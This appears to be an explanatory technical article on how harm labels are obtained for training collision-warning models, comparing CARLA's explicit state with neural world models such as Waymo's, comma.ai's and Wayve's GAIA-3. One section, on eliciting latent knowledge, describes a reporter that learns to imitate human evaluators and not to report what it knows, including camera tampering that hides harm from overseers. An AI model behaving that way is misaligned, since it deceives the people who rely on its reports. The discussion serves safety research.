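# Harm labels when the training simulator is a learned world model

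## How simulators supply harm labels, and what a neural world model is

A harm label is a record of whether a defined harm, such as a collision, occurred in a sequence of events. Developers of self-driving cars and robots use these labels to train networks to warn of harm before it happens. Simulators are a convenient source of labels because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a program can detect it without human help. Traditional explicit-state simulators, such as physics engines, store the position, speed and contacts of every object and update them step by step. Developers now also train and test their systems in neural world models, which are networks that learn from recordings to predict what follows from a scene and an action. A neural world model outputs video, other sensor data or vectors of numbers. It keeps no list of objects, so a program cannot look up whether a collision occurred.

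### A struck pedestrian in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that many research groups use. Suppose a simulated car approaches a zebra crossing at 8 metres per second and a pedestrian steps out. CARLA advances its world in short steps called ticks, and at every tick it holds a record for each "actor", including the car and the pedestrian. CARLA's source documentation lists the record's fields as an identity number, a transform (position and orientation), velocity, angular velocity and acceleration. According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, the simulator sends these records to the user's program once per tick. The records are privileged state when developers compute labels from them but hide them from the model being trained.

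We write *s* for the state at one tick. In one such state, the centre of the car is 30.0 m along the road, and the car is 4.6 m long, so its front bumper is at 32.3 m. The pedestrian stands in the lane with the near edge of the body at 32.25 m. The two bodies overlap by 5 cm, so a few lines of code can return "collision". One tick earlier, at twenty ticks per second, the bumper was at 31.9 m and the code returned "no collision", so the time of the harm is known to within a twentieth of a second.

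In general the label is a function of the state:

y = h(s), with y = 1 for harm and y = 0 for no harm.

Two forms of the rule *h* are common:

- Overlap: h(s) = 1 if the volume of the car and the volume of the pedestrian intersect.
- Threshold: h(s) = 1 if a measure of the contact, such as its force or speed, exceeds a limit τ.

A rollout is one simulated sequence of events under a series of actions. The whole rollout gets the label y = 1 if h(s) = 1 at any tick.

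*HABIT* (2025), a pedestrian benchmark for CARLA, uses the overlap rule to check whether its pedestrians are about to walk into walls or parked vehicles. For contacts, CARLA's *Sensors reference* describes a collision detector that emits one event per collision per frame. Each event records the frame number, the time, both actors and the impulse, which is force multiplied by its duration. A developer who cares only about serious impacts can set τ on the impulse. In *Predicting and Attending to Damaging Collisions for Placing Everyday Objects* (2021), which studies a robot that puts down household objects, the simulator similarly marked a motion as damaging if it detected a collision faster than 0.1 metres per second. That rule labelled 11,807 motions without human review, 48.7% of them as damaging. Logging of this kind scales well. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End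 Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) ran existing driving agents in CARLA and collected thousands of their crashes, each with its frame number and the type of object the car hit.

The rule can also cover harm that an action makes unavoidable. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, steered a ball through a maze in the physics engine MuJoCo. They called an action a hazard if the ball touched a wall or a block during the action or during the braking that followed. Computing this label requires branching the simulation from each logged moment, braking, and checking for contact, while the logged episode continues with some other action. Hazards made up 16.8% of the logged actions.

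These labels are exact only with respect to the stored state and the rule. Both the geometry that *h* reads and its code can be wrong. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that CARLA exposes only bounding boxes for objects such as light poles, and that the poles' boxes stick out over the lane. An overlap rule would therefore report a crash when a car enters the empty part of a box. Tenable's *CVE-2024-33903*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, records that CARLA's collision sensor mishandled some situations with pedestrians or bicycles in versions up to 0.9.15.2. Developers can find and fix errors like these because they can check the labels against the stored state.

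### Training a harm reporter

A harm reporter is a model trained on harm labels to predict whether a situation or plan leads to harm. To train one, a developer runs many rollouts. At each step the simulator renders what the car's camera would show, *o*, and the driving software proposes an action, *a*. A separate program reads the state of the same rollout and computes the harm label, *y*. The reporter receives *o* and *a* and outputs a probability of harm, r(o, a). The loss is −log r if harm occurred and −log(1 − r) if it did not, and training adjusts the reporter's weights to lower the average loss. The state influences the reporter only through *y*.

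The average penalty is lowest when r(o, a) equals the share of cases with image o and action a that end in harm. A reporter can therefore learn about people the camera misses. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) includes a CARLA scene in which a van stands beside a zebra crossing and a pedestrian behind it suddenly crosses in front of a car with a dashboard camera. If three in ten such approaches at full speed end in a collision, the best possible reporter outputs 0.3 when the image shows the van, even though no frame has yet shown a person. In a second variant, the pedestrian is visible at first and then disappears behind the van, so a reporter that also receives earlier frames can predict collisions much more accurately. If the rear of the car clips a cyclist in a turn, a forward camera never shows the collision, but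 the collision detector still logs it.

When a simulator has explicit state, a developer can even measure how much of a pedestrian is hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) rendered 573 CARLA frames twice, the second time without the objects that blocked the view, and compared how many pixels each pedestrian occupied. Of 3,293 pedestrians, 1,493 had more than a fifth of their pixels blocked.

Many harm reporters take a planner's latent as input instead of the image. A latent is the vector or grid of numbers in which a network encodes a scene. For example, *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a failure classifier on latents and took its labels from each test environment's simulator. Using latents is convenient and takes little compute, but it is risky because the reporter must give the same verdict to any two states with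 the same latent, however good the labels are.

Mootz and colleagues measured how much this can matter using 600 pairs of maze scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same push was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The block was plainly visible in the images. They trained the same small classifier on three different latents and calibrated each version to accept about 2% of all hazards. The classifier told apart none of the pairs when it used the latent of a planner trained without harm labels. It told apart 10% when the labels were added to the planner's own training, and 86% when it used the latent of a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The filter using the separate encoder also refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the filter on the planner's latent. The experiment covers one maze and one planner, so the percentages will not carry over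 to a car, but it shows that even perfect labels can be of little use when the classifier's input has lost the information about the obstacle.

### Why the labels matter for AI safety

AI-safety researchers want harm reporters for the more general purpose of finding out what a planning system's plan would cause. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences keep a diamond on the screen only because somebody has tampered with the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. The paper therefore proposes attaching a second output, called the reporter,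 to that computation and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

If people produce the training answers by watching the video, two very different reporters fit those answers. The "direct translator" reads the answer off the predictor's internal representation, while the "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but where people err, the human simulator fits the labels better. Christiano and colleagues note that a ground-truth label in place of human judgment would help, and an explicit-state simulator supplies one for collisions. Every rollout in which the car hits somebody off camera then counts against a reporter that imitates a viewer.

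They do not think better labels would solve the problem in the worst case, and later work gives a formal reason. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator who rewards an AI's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable AI learns to reproduce the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own best beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the same outcome remains possible for any training method that does not favor some equally capable AIs over others.

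The second theorem is relevant to CARLA. A reporter that makes no errors in simulation may have learned to predict the collision detector's output, which is not quite the same as predicting injury on a street. The first theorem is more worrying for learned simulators because a trained network's errors tend to be systematic. "Sufficiently capable" here means behaving optimally under any change to the environment, a strong idealisation that no current harm reporter comes close to meeting. Still, training rewards a reporter for agreeing with the label even when the label is wrong.

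### Inside a neural world model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, define a world model by its function: it predicts how the relevant parts of the world will evolve, in robotics usually under a given action. They credit Ha and Schmidhuber with popularising the term, through work in which agents learned inside the imagined environment of a compact network. Architectures vary, but for a driving model the usual steps are these:

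1. An encoder E turns the latest camera frames into a latent, z = E(o).
2. A dynamics network f takes the latent and a candidate action, say "brake", and predicts the next latent, z′ = f(z, a). Often it outputs a probability distribution and the program draws a sample from it.
3. The program feeds z′ back into f with the next action, and repeats this for as long as the rollout should last.
4. A decoder, if there is one, turns each predicted latent into a frame that people can watch.

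Only the first step uses a real observation. From then on the network works from its own predictions.

The training data are recordings of frames, the actions taken, and the frames that followed. Training adjusts the networks until their predictions match what came next. No step requires an entry for "pedestrian", and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, point out that such models train without access to privileged state. To get warnings of harm, they add a classifier on the latent, either while the world model is training or afterwards. That classifier is a harm reporter, and its labels have to come from outside the model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, assume a dataset whose labels record whether the true but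 unknown state violated safety.

On a real robot, an extra sensor can sometimes stand in for the missing record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and labelled a moment as a failure when a thermal camera showed the wax above about 72 °C. A safety filter on a world model that received only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Its labels were correct, but as with the block in the maze, correct labels alone did not teach the model to detect the hazard reliably. The researchers then trained a second model that still received only colour images but also had to predict the thermal images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though the temperature at which it did so varied a good deal because colour images reveal little about heat.

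Two families of neural world model give a labeller different material to work with. A video diffusion model starts from random noise with the dimensions of a video clip and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the preceding frames and the action, to produce a coherent clip. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, contrast this with autoregressive models, which generate the future piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. Some systems, such as the early driving world model GAIA-1, combine the two. GAIA-1's autoregressive network predicts compressed tokens that represent the coming scene, and a diffusion decoder renders them as video.

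A latent-only model predicts latents without generating an image of the scene. The best-known type is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its training compares the predicted latent with the latent that the encoder computes from the real next frame. Not having to reproduce pixels saves computing time, and the model doesn't need to learn visual details such as the texture of asphalt. It also lets the encoder discard anything that does not help it predict its own next latent. The planner that lost the block in the maze experiment was a model of this type.

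Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two families. People can inspect generated video, but it can look coherent even when contacts between objects are wrong or objects disappear. Latent rollouts are fast but hard to audit because they may lack the variables a person would check.

### What disappears with the explicit state

*A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the explicit modelling of a physical simulator with the internal representation of a world model. This difference matters in practice for harm labels because the rule *h* takes the simulator state *s* as input, while a neural world model provides only its internal representation *z* and perhaps some frames.

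| What *h* relies on | In CARLA | In a neural world model |
|---|---|---|
| Object identity | One number per actor for the whole episode | Patches of image that may merge, change or vanish between frames |
| Metric geometry | Positions and sizes in metres | Apparent sizes, from which somebody must estimate distance |
| Contact events | A logged event with both actors and the impulse | Two shapes that meet on screen, with no impulse to compare with τ |
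| Hidden objects | A record like any other | At most a trace in the latent |
| Exact resets | The program restores *s* and runs a different action | The program can reuse the opening frames, which fit many different worlds |

To find out whether braking would have prevented a collision, a developer has to reset the simulator to the same situation and rerun it, changing only the action. The scene pairs in the maze depended on this control. With a neural world model, a developer can fix the random seed and get the same video again, but this does not restore a pedestrian who was not visible in the opening frames. Two rollouts may therefore differ because of the plan, or because the network filled in the space behind the van differently.

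A latent may well still encode where the pedestrian is, but no documented field holds that position, so a person or another network has to recover it.

Three symbols help to keep the possible errors apart, each with the value 1 for harm and 0 for no harm:

- **Y**, the real outcome: whether the harm would occur if the car carried out the same plan in the same real situation.
- **D**, the depicted outcome: whether the harm occurs in the rollout.
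- **L**, the label: what the dataset records.

In CARLA the label is L = h(s), and apart from bugs L equals D, because the stored state is the rollout. D can still differ from what would happen on a real road. In a neural world model no rule computes D, so L is an estimate of D, which is itself a network's prediction of Y. Suppose that in reality the car would hit the pedestrian (Y = 1), but the generated video shows the pedestrian stopping at the kerb (D = 0), and a careful viewer records no collision (L = 0). The label then has an inherited error, meaning that it describes the video correctly but is wrong about the real street.

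## Which simulators are now learned, and what they still expose

By December 2026 at least one company, comma.ai, had shipped driving software trained entirely inside a neural world model. The company makes an add-on driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, generates camera and lidar data with a neural world model and trains its driving software in simulation, but has published less about how the two connect. Wayve, a British developer, presents its world model GAIA-3 mainly as a tool for evaluation. The three companies keep different amounts of explicit state, which determines how much of a harm label a program can still compute.

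### Waymo

Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. Its engineers built it by further training Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, to output lidar as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a labeller gets depth in metres, but the model generates these depths just as it generates the images.

Engineers control Waymo's world model in three ways. Driving actions set the path of the Waymo car. A scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Text prompts change the weather or the time of day, or add something unusual, such as an elephant. Waymo can also rerun a recorded drive along a new route, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. That test requires a judgment about harm. Waymo's announcement does not explain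 how the company makes that judgment, and it mentions neither harm labels nor an output that lists objects.

Other parts of Waymo's system still keep some explicit state. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model that represents objects, their attributes and the road in a compact structured form, alongside learned vectors. In one example, a generative network produces all the camera and lidar data from this structured representation. According to Waymo, the structured form also provides "strong verifiable feedback signals" for reinforcement learning (training the driving software with rewards and penalties) and for the Critic, a model that evaluates driving. A program could check a path against these objects much as it would in CARLA. The February announcement does not state whether the World Model uses the same representation, though its layout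 control suggests something similar.

The evidence that Waymo trains on the World Model's output is strong but indirect. Waymo uses its simulator for training and testing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, with making reinforcement learning possible. That passage links to the World Model announcement. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo and its competitor Waabi train vehicles in world models. None of these accounts gives the share of training that uses generated sensor data.

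Axios also quotes Philip Koopman, an embodied-AI safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo has a partial answer in its structured representation and its records of real driving, which the Critic examines along with simulated miles. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so if that model tends to overlook a certain kind of pedestrian, all three could do the same.

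Waymo says in its announcement that its model is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Google DeepMind has also placed its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds and tested robot policies in its Veo video model. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) presented Genie 3's successor in *Genie 4* on October 27, 2026. Only selected testers have access to Genie 4, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*.

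### How comma.ai trains a driver without harm labels

A network that copies recorded human driving learns only from situations human drivers got into. On the road, small steering errors carry it away from the path a human would have taken. It has no examples of how to return, so the errors grow. To teach recovery, comma.ai needs a simulator that can show what the cameras would see after a mistake.

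comma.ai's earlier simulator took a real image with a depth map and redrew the scene from a shifted viewpoint. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) lists the drawbacks of this "reprojective" method. It assumes that everything else in the scene stands still, and comma.ai typically limited shifts to less than 4 metres to keep the images usable. The redrawn images also contained flaws that grew with the shift, and the driving network learned to infer the right correction from them.

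comma.ai replaced this simulator in two stages. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, a world model supplied the plans that the driving network learned from, while the images still came from reprojection. In *openpilot 0.11*, released in March 2026, the world model supplied both. The training now works as follows:

1. A compression network turns two camera views, one narrow and one wide, into a latent of 16,384 numbers.
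2. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters generates the next latent, five times per simulated second, for up to seven seconds. It receives the previous two seconds of frames, the commanded motion of the car and one second of frames from later in the recording. comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of driving video from its fleet, or about 42,000 hours.
3. An extra output of the world model, the "plan head", predicts the path the car should take. It learned this from the paths that human drivers took.
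4. The driving policy, a much smaller network that sees only the past two seconds, drives inside the generated video while the program adds disturbances such as steering lag. Training moves the policy's action towards the action that the world model suggests.

The frames from later in the recording make this work. Suppose the human driver stayed in the centre of the lane and the simulator pushes the car half a metre to the left. A plan head that received only past frames would have the same weakness as the copying network, because the recordings rarely show anyone recovering from such a push. If the model also receives frames that show the car back in the centre a few seconds later, its plan has to lead there. Goff and colleagues call this "anchoring" the model to a future state. They call the resulting target, which is the ideal curvature and acceleration in the current situation, the "action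 ground truth".

The target is a\* = g(past frames, future frames), while the policy outputs a = π(past frames). Training shrinks the difference between a and a\*. The target therefore depends on information that the policy never sees, as a harm label computed from privileged state does in CARLA. But here that information is a recording of what a human driver did next, and the target is an action to copy, so training doesn't require knowing whether the car hit something.

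This simulator keeps very little explicit state. The program has a record of the motion it commanded for its own car, and comma.ai checks whether the video matches it by estimating the camera's movement from the generated frames. The program has no comparable record for other road users. A separate part of the driving model estimates lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, but these outputs only feed the display, except for a fallback that uses the car ahead. To test how well version 0.10 detected a stopped car, comma.ai ran 25 scenarios in CARLA, where the stopped car's exact position was known.

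comma.ai expects the learned simulator to end the cheating as well, provided that the policy remains smaller than the simulator. That is an argument about the relative capacity of the two networks, and the release notes offer no direct test of it.

### What the imitation cannot teach about harm

Training a policy to copy people can produce careful driving, since people give cyclists room and the policy will tend to do the same. But it gives the policy no measure of what would happen if it did something else. Suppose two policies both steer half a metre away from the target, one towards an empty shoulder and the other towards a cyclist. If the loss depends only on the distance from the target, both receive the same penalty. Neither policy estimates the probability of a collision, and nothing in the training would make such an estimate accurate.

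Anchoring makes it harder to collect harm labels from the same rollouts. Goff and colleagues show generated frames in which a traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. If a car approached a zebra crossing much too fast, the video would still have to converge on a recorded future, usually one in which the driver continued undisturbed. The network could make this happen by having a pedestrian wait or leaving the pedestrian out. Nearly all the labels would then be 0, and a harm reporter could achieve a low average loss by always predicting almost no risk.

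Without the anchor, the simulation could continue through the consequences of a mistake. The plan head would then lose the information it needs to suggest a recovery, and the world model would have to depict crashes after learning from recordings that contain very few. Anchoring suits comma.ai's purpose of teaching a car to return to normal driving, but a harm reporter needs examples in which the car fails to return.

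### GAIA-3 and testing in generated video

The Decoder reported that by 2023 GAIA-1, the first model in Wayve's series, had learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes the second version, which takes the car's motion, road features and the configuration of other road users as inputs, and generates video for several cameras at once. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve pre-trained it on ten times as much data.

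*Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) reports that Wayve's GAIA-3 can replay a real drive with a different path for the car while keeping the rest of the scene consistent. This lets Wayve turn an uneventful recording into a dangerous scenario and test how its driving software responds. Wayve presents GAIA-3 as a tool for evaluation and validation, not as a source of harm labels for training, so any harm label would be used to score an existing policy.

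The recorded drive can supply some of the missing state. If Wayve knows where the other road users were, a program can check whether the car's new path overlaps with their recorded positions, without using the generated video. This method treats everyone as moving exactly as they did in the recording, so a pedestrian who would have jumped back from the car counts as hit.

James reports that early studies found a close match between tests in GAIA-3 and real-world driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the share of rejected synthetic tests fivefold. Wayve is also working with Warwick Manufacturing Group on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate the use of such models in safety evaluation. Waabi told Axios that its simulator had a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on paired tests of whether a vehicle drives the same way in simulation and in reality. These results are encouraging for ordinary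 driving, but they don't measure how often a simulator shows a near miss where a real drive would have ended in a collision. Collisions are so rare that a simulator could get most of them wrong and still score very well on average. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

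### Ordering simulators by the state they expose

Learned simulators differ widely in what they give a labeller to work with. Reconstructed scenes are among the more explicit, since they store 3D geometry. A common type, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits many small coloured blobs to recordings of a real drive. Waymo points out that such reconstructions break down visually when the new route departs too far from the original, because no camera recorded the missing surfaces. *InfiniCube* (2025) generates large driving scenes in 3D, and gives collision detection as one reason for wanting a 3D representation.

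Other systems, such as MagicDrive, generate video from a layout. *LMGenDrive* (2026) describes MagicDrive's inputs as detailed maps and bounding boxes. The model in *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2025) outputs depth along with video. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a model that generates video frame by frame and that users can control with robot commands.

Some world models generate no images. *LMGenDrive* cites LAW, a driving model whose world-model component learns only to predict the hidden features of the next frame. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), also for driving, combines a joint-embedding predictive architecture with planning in latent space.

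| What the simulator exposes | Examples | What a program can compute about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full physics state | CARLA | Contacts and impulses, including for hidden objects |
| Reconstructed scene | InfiniCube, 3D Gaussian splats | Overlap with stored surfaces; moving objects need their own tracks |
| Layout-conditioned video | MagicDrive, GAIA-2, Waymo World Model | Overlap in the requested layout, which the video may not follow |
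| Video with lidar or depth | GEM, Waymo World Model | Distance to visible surfaces |
| Plain video | GWM-1, comma.ai's world model | At most the commanded motion of the car or robot |
| Latents only | LAW, ActWorld-JEPA | Nothing until somebody trains a decoder |

The order reflects access, not realism. CARLA's pedestrians may behave less like real people than those in a generated video, even though CARLA's labels for them are exact. Some systems fit more than one row, and the Waymo World Model appears twice because it both accepts layouts and generates lidar.

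The layout row needs care because a layout is an instruction to the network, which may not follow it exactly. For example, if an engineer requests a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, the generated video might show the pedestrian a metre further away, on the kerb. A program that checks the layout would then report a collision (L = 1), although none occurs in the video (D = 0). The driving software receives only the video, so it would be penalised for hitting a pedestrian who was not in its way in that video.

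Occupancy models fall between the reconstructed scenes and the video generators. *World Models* (2026) describes OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the 3D space around the car will be filled and how the car will move. A program can check whether the car's body enters a filled part, but it needs to know what fills that part to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. The categories may blur further as models gain new outputs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, generates both video frames and explicit 3D geometry.

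Papers also use "state" more loosely than this ordering does. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes GAIA-1's latent tokens as the state of the world model. These tokens are a state only in the sense that the network predicts the future from them.

### A pedestrian the model has not drawn yet

In a neural world model, the fact a label should record may not exist yet. In the earlier example, a car approaches a zebra crossing at 8 metres per second, with a van parked beside the crossing. In CARLA, the developer's program has either placed a pedestrian behind the van or not, and the simulator records which from the first tick, even though the camera cannot see behind the van.

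Now suppose a neural world model receives only the opening frames and the action "keep going", and generates the next few seconds twice:

- In the first rollout, a person steps out from behind the van when the car's bumper is 4 metres away. Even if the car brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 4.6 metres to stop, so it hits the person. The depicted outcome is D = 1.
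- In the second rollout, the car passes the van and the pavement behind it is empty. The depicted outcome is D = 0.

Both videos are reasonable continuations of the same opening frames, and they differ because of the random noise used in generation. The model stores no other record of the street, so it makes little sense to ask which video shows who was really behind the van at the start.

Sometimes there is more evidence about what happens next. Feet visible under the van would make the first continuation much more likely, and the latent could preserve that clue. A layout that includes a pedestrian behind the van, or anchor frames that show somebody on the far kerb, largely determine the outcome in advance.

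A model can also fail to preserve something it has already drawn. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details in Genie 4 can drift over time. Its example is a castle that has an extra tower when the visitor returns. In a street scene, a person who walks behind a van might never reappear.

A label for the opening frames can still have a clear meaning if it refers to the whole range of continuations:

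p(o, a) = P(D = 1 | o, a)

The harm label can be the probability that a rollout depicts harm, given the opening frames *o* and the planned actions *a*. A developer can estimate this probability by sampling rollouts. If 24 of 200 end in a collision, the estimate is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.02. The developer can also label each rollout 0 or 1 and leave the averaging to the harm reporter's training.

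The arithmetic is the same as in CARLA, but in a neural world model the probability that somebody is behind a van depends on what the network learned from its recordings, not on how often a developer's program places somebody there. Generating 20,000 rollouts instead of 200 would estimate the network's probability more precisely, but would not bring that probability closer to the real one.

The developer can also use these probabilities to compare plans. Suppose the developer generates another 200 rollouts in which the car slows down before it reaches the van, and two end in a collision. Within this world model, slowing down has reduced the risk from 12% to 1%. This does not show that slowing down would have saved the person in the first rollout, because a new rollout may contain no such person. The developer could instead generate several continuations from the frames where the person appears,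 each with a different action, so that all of them start with the same person in view. But by then the car is 4 metres away and cannot stop in time, and the decision that mattered was whether to slow down before anyone was visible.

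## Judging harm from the generated video

An estimate such as "24 of 200 rollouts end in a collision" requires somebody or something to decide, for each of the 200 videos, whether it shows a collision. The most direct way to decide is to look at the frames. The world model generates a video *v*, a visual judge *J* examines it, and the verdict becomes the harm label:

L = J(v)

The judge can be a person, an object detector combined with a geometric rule, a trained classifier, or a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text). Any of them can miss a harm that the video depicts (D = 1, L = 0) or report one that it doesn't depict (D = 0, L = 1). The video may also depict the wrong outcome, and a judge often cannot tell this from the frames.

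### People

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked human verdicts on generated videos against more than 1,600 real-robot trials. They fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The resulting model, Veo (Robotics), takes an image of the scene and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates what four cameras would show: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist.

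The two-armed robot had five tasks, such as putting a bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The team tested eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with misspelt or Spanish instructions. In each rollout, the policy chose actions, the world model generated the resulting camera images, and the policy reacted to those images. The video ended after eight seconds, and a person marked the task as a success or a failure. The team then ran the same combinations on real robots. The team scored task success, but a harm label would need the same procedure.

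To compare the rankings of the policies, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy it is misordered with, then averages these differences over the *n* policies. A perfect ranking scores 0. The researchers also computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line.

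Veo (Robotics) ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. Neither MMRV, which measures ranking errors, nor correlation penalises this much. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, but in 50%, 30% and 35% of generated videos. The MMRV is only 0.03 and the correlation is 0.91, although every prediction is 20 to 30 percentage points too low. This matters little to a developer who only wants to pick the best policy. But a harm reporter outputs a probability, so its training labels need to get the frequency of harm right as well as the order.

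The low rates probably come more from the videos than from the people who scored them. Choromanski and colleagues say the model handles contact with small objects poorly, and they show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. A scorer can see that something has gone wrong in such a video but still has to mark it as a success or a failure.

The team also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For the policy that did best in the ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Across these kinds of change, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though a correlation over so few conditions is a rough guide.

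The study came closest to harm labelling in its search for unsafe behaviour. The researchers generated scenes that contained a hazard and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those in which safety depended on both the image and the instruction. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying in it. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt these scenes with props and report that the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour.

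The study provides good evidence that people can find real hazards by watching generated video. It doesn't give an error rate for harm labels, because it doesn't count how many apparent hazards failed to reproduce or how many real ones the videos left out.

Human judgment is also slow, and raters disagree. Because of that disagreement, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) collected five independent ratings per video when evaluating Google DeepMind's game-playing agent. With five ratings each, labelling 20,000 eight-second rollouts would take 222 hours of uninterrupted viewing.

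### Object detectors with geometric rules

A program can take over from the viewer if it first recovers something like the state that CARLA stores. An object detector draws a box around every car and pedestrian in a frame, a second step estimates where each of them stands in metres, and the overlap rule *h* from CARLA then runs on this estimated state ŝ:

L = h(ŝ)

The estimate of distance is the weak link. For a simple camera, the distance to a person is roughly

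Z = f · H / b

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *H* is the person's height in metres and *b* is the height of the box in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 170 pixels tall puts a 1.7-metre adult 10 metres away. If the person is in fact a 1.4-metre child, the distance is 8.2 metres. Very close to the car, where the label is decided, the person's legs may drop out of the image, and then the box no longer measures height at all. In the zebra-crossing example the two bodies overlapped by 5 cm, and a single camera can't resolve that.

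Drive-WM, an earlier driving world model, computed rewards by applying rules to the output of 3D perception networks. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) argues that these networks are sensitive to details such as camera position, so the rewards transfer poorly to other vehicles and datasets. Generated video makes this worse because there is no physical camera to calibrate. A world model that also generates depth or lidar removes some of the guesswork, as long as the depth agrees with the image.

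A geometric rule is useful because a developer can inspect it. If a label looks wrong, the boxes and distances show which estimate failed. Rules also work very well where the screen displays the outcome. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so the SIMA Team wrote programs that read pop-up messages and menus to detect whether the agent had completed a task. This method would not work for a generated street scene, which displays no message when a car hits somebody.

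### Classifiers trained on known outcomes

A classifier can learn to link frames to outcomes from videos whose outcomes are known. An explicit-state simulator can produce many such videos. Yang and colleagues used this idea to build Video2Reward, the judge for their driving world model ReSim.

Video2Reward was trained on driving clips recorded in the simulator CARLA. One program drove competently, while another picked steering and speed at random from preset values, which produced many dangerous situations. CARLA gave each clip an infraction score, which falls when the car collides with something, runs a red light, leaves the road or drives unreasonably slowly. Video2Reward learned to predict this score from the frames of 35,000 clips. It passes every frame through DINOv2, a general-purpose image network whose weights stay fixed, and a small trainable network combines the results into a predicted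 score.

Yang and colleagues then applied the judge, Video2Reward, to realistic scenes. ReSim, which was trained on real driving videos as well as CARLA clips, generates a video of what would follow a planned path, and Video2Reward scores it. Because the judge was never trained on real streets, the method relies on DINOv2 representing rendered and photographed streets similarly. If it works, labels computed from one simulator's privileged state can train a judge for another simulator that has no such state.

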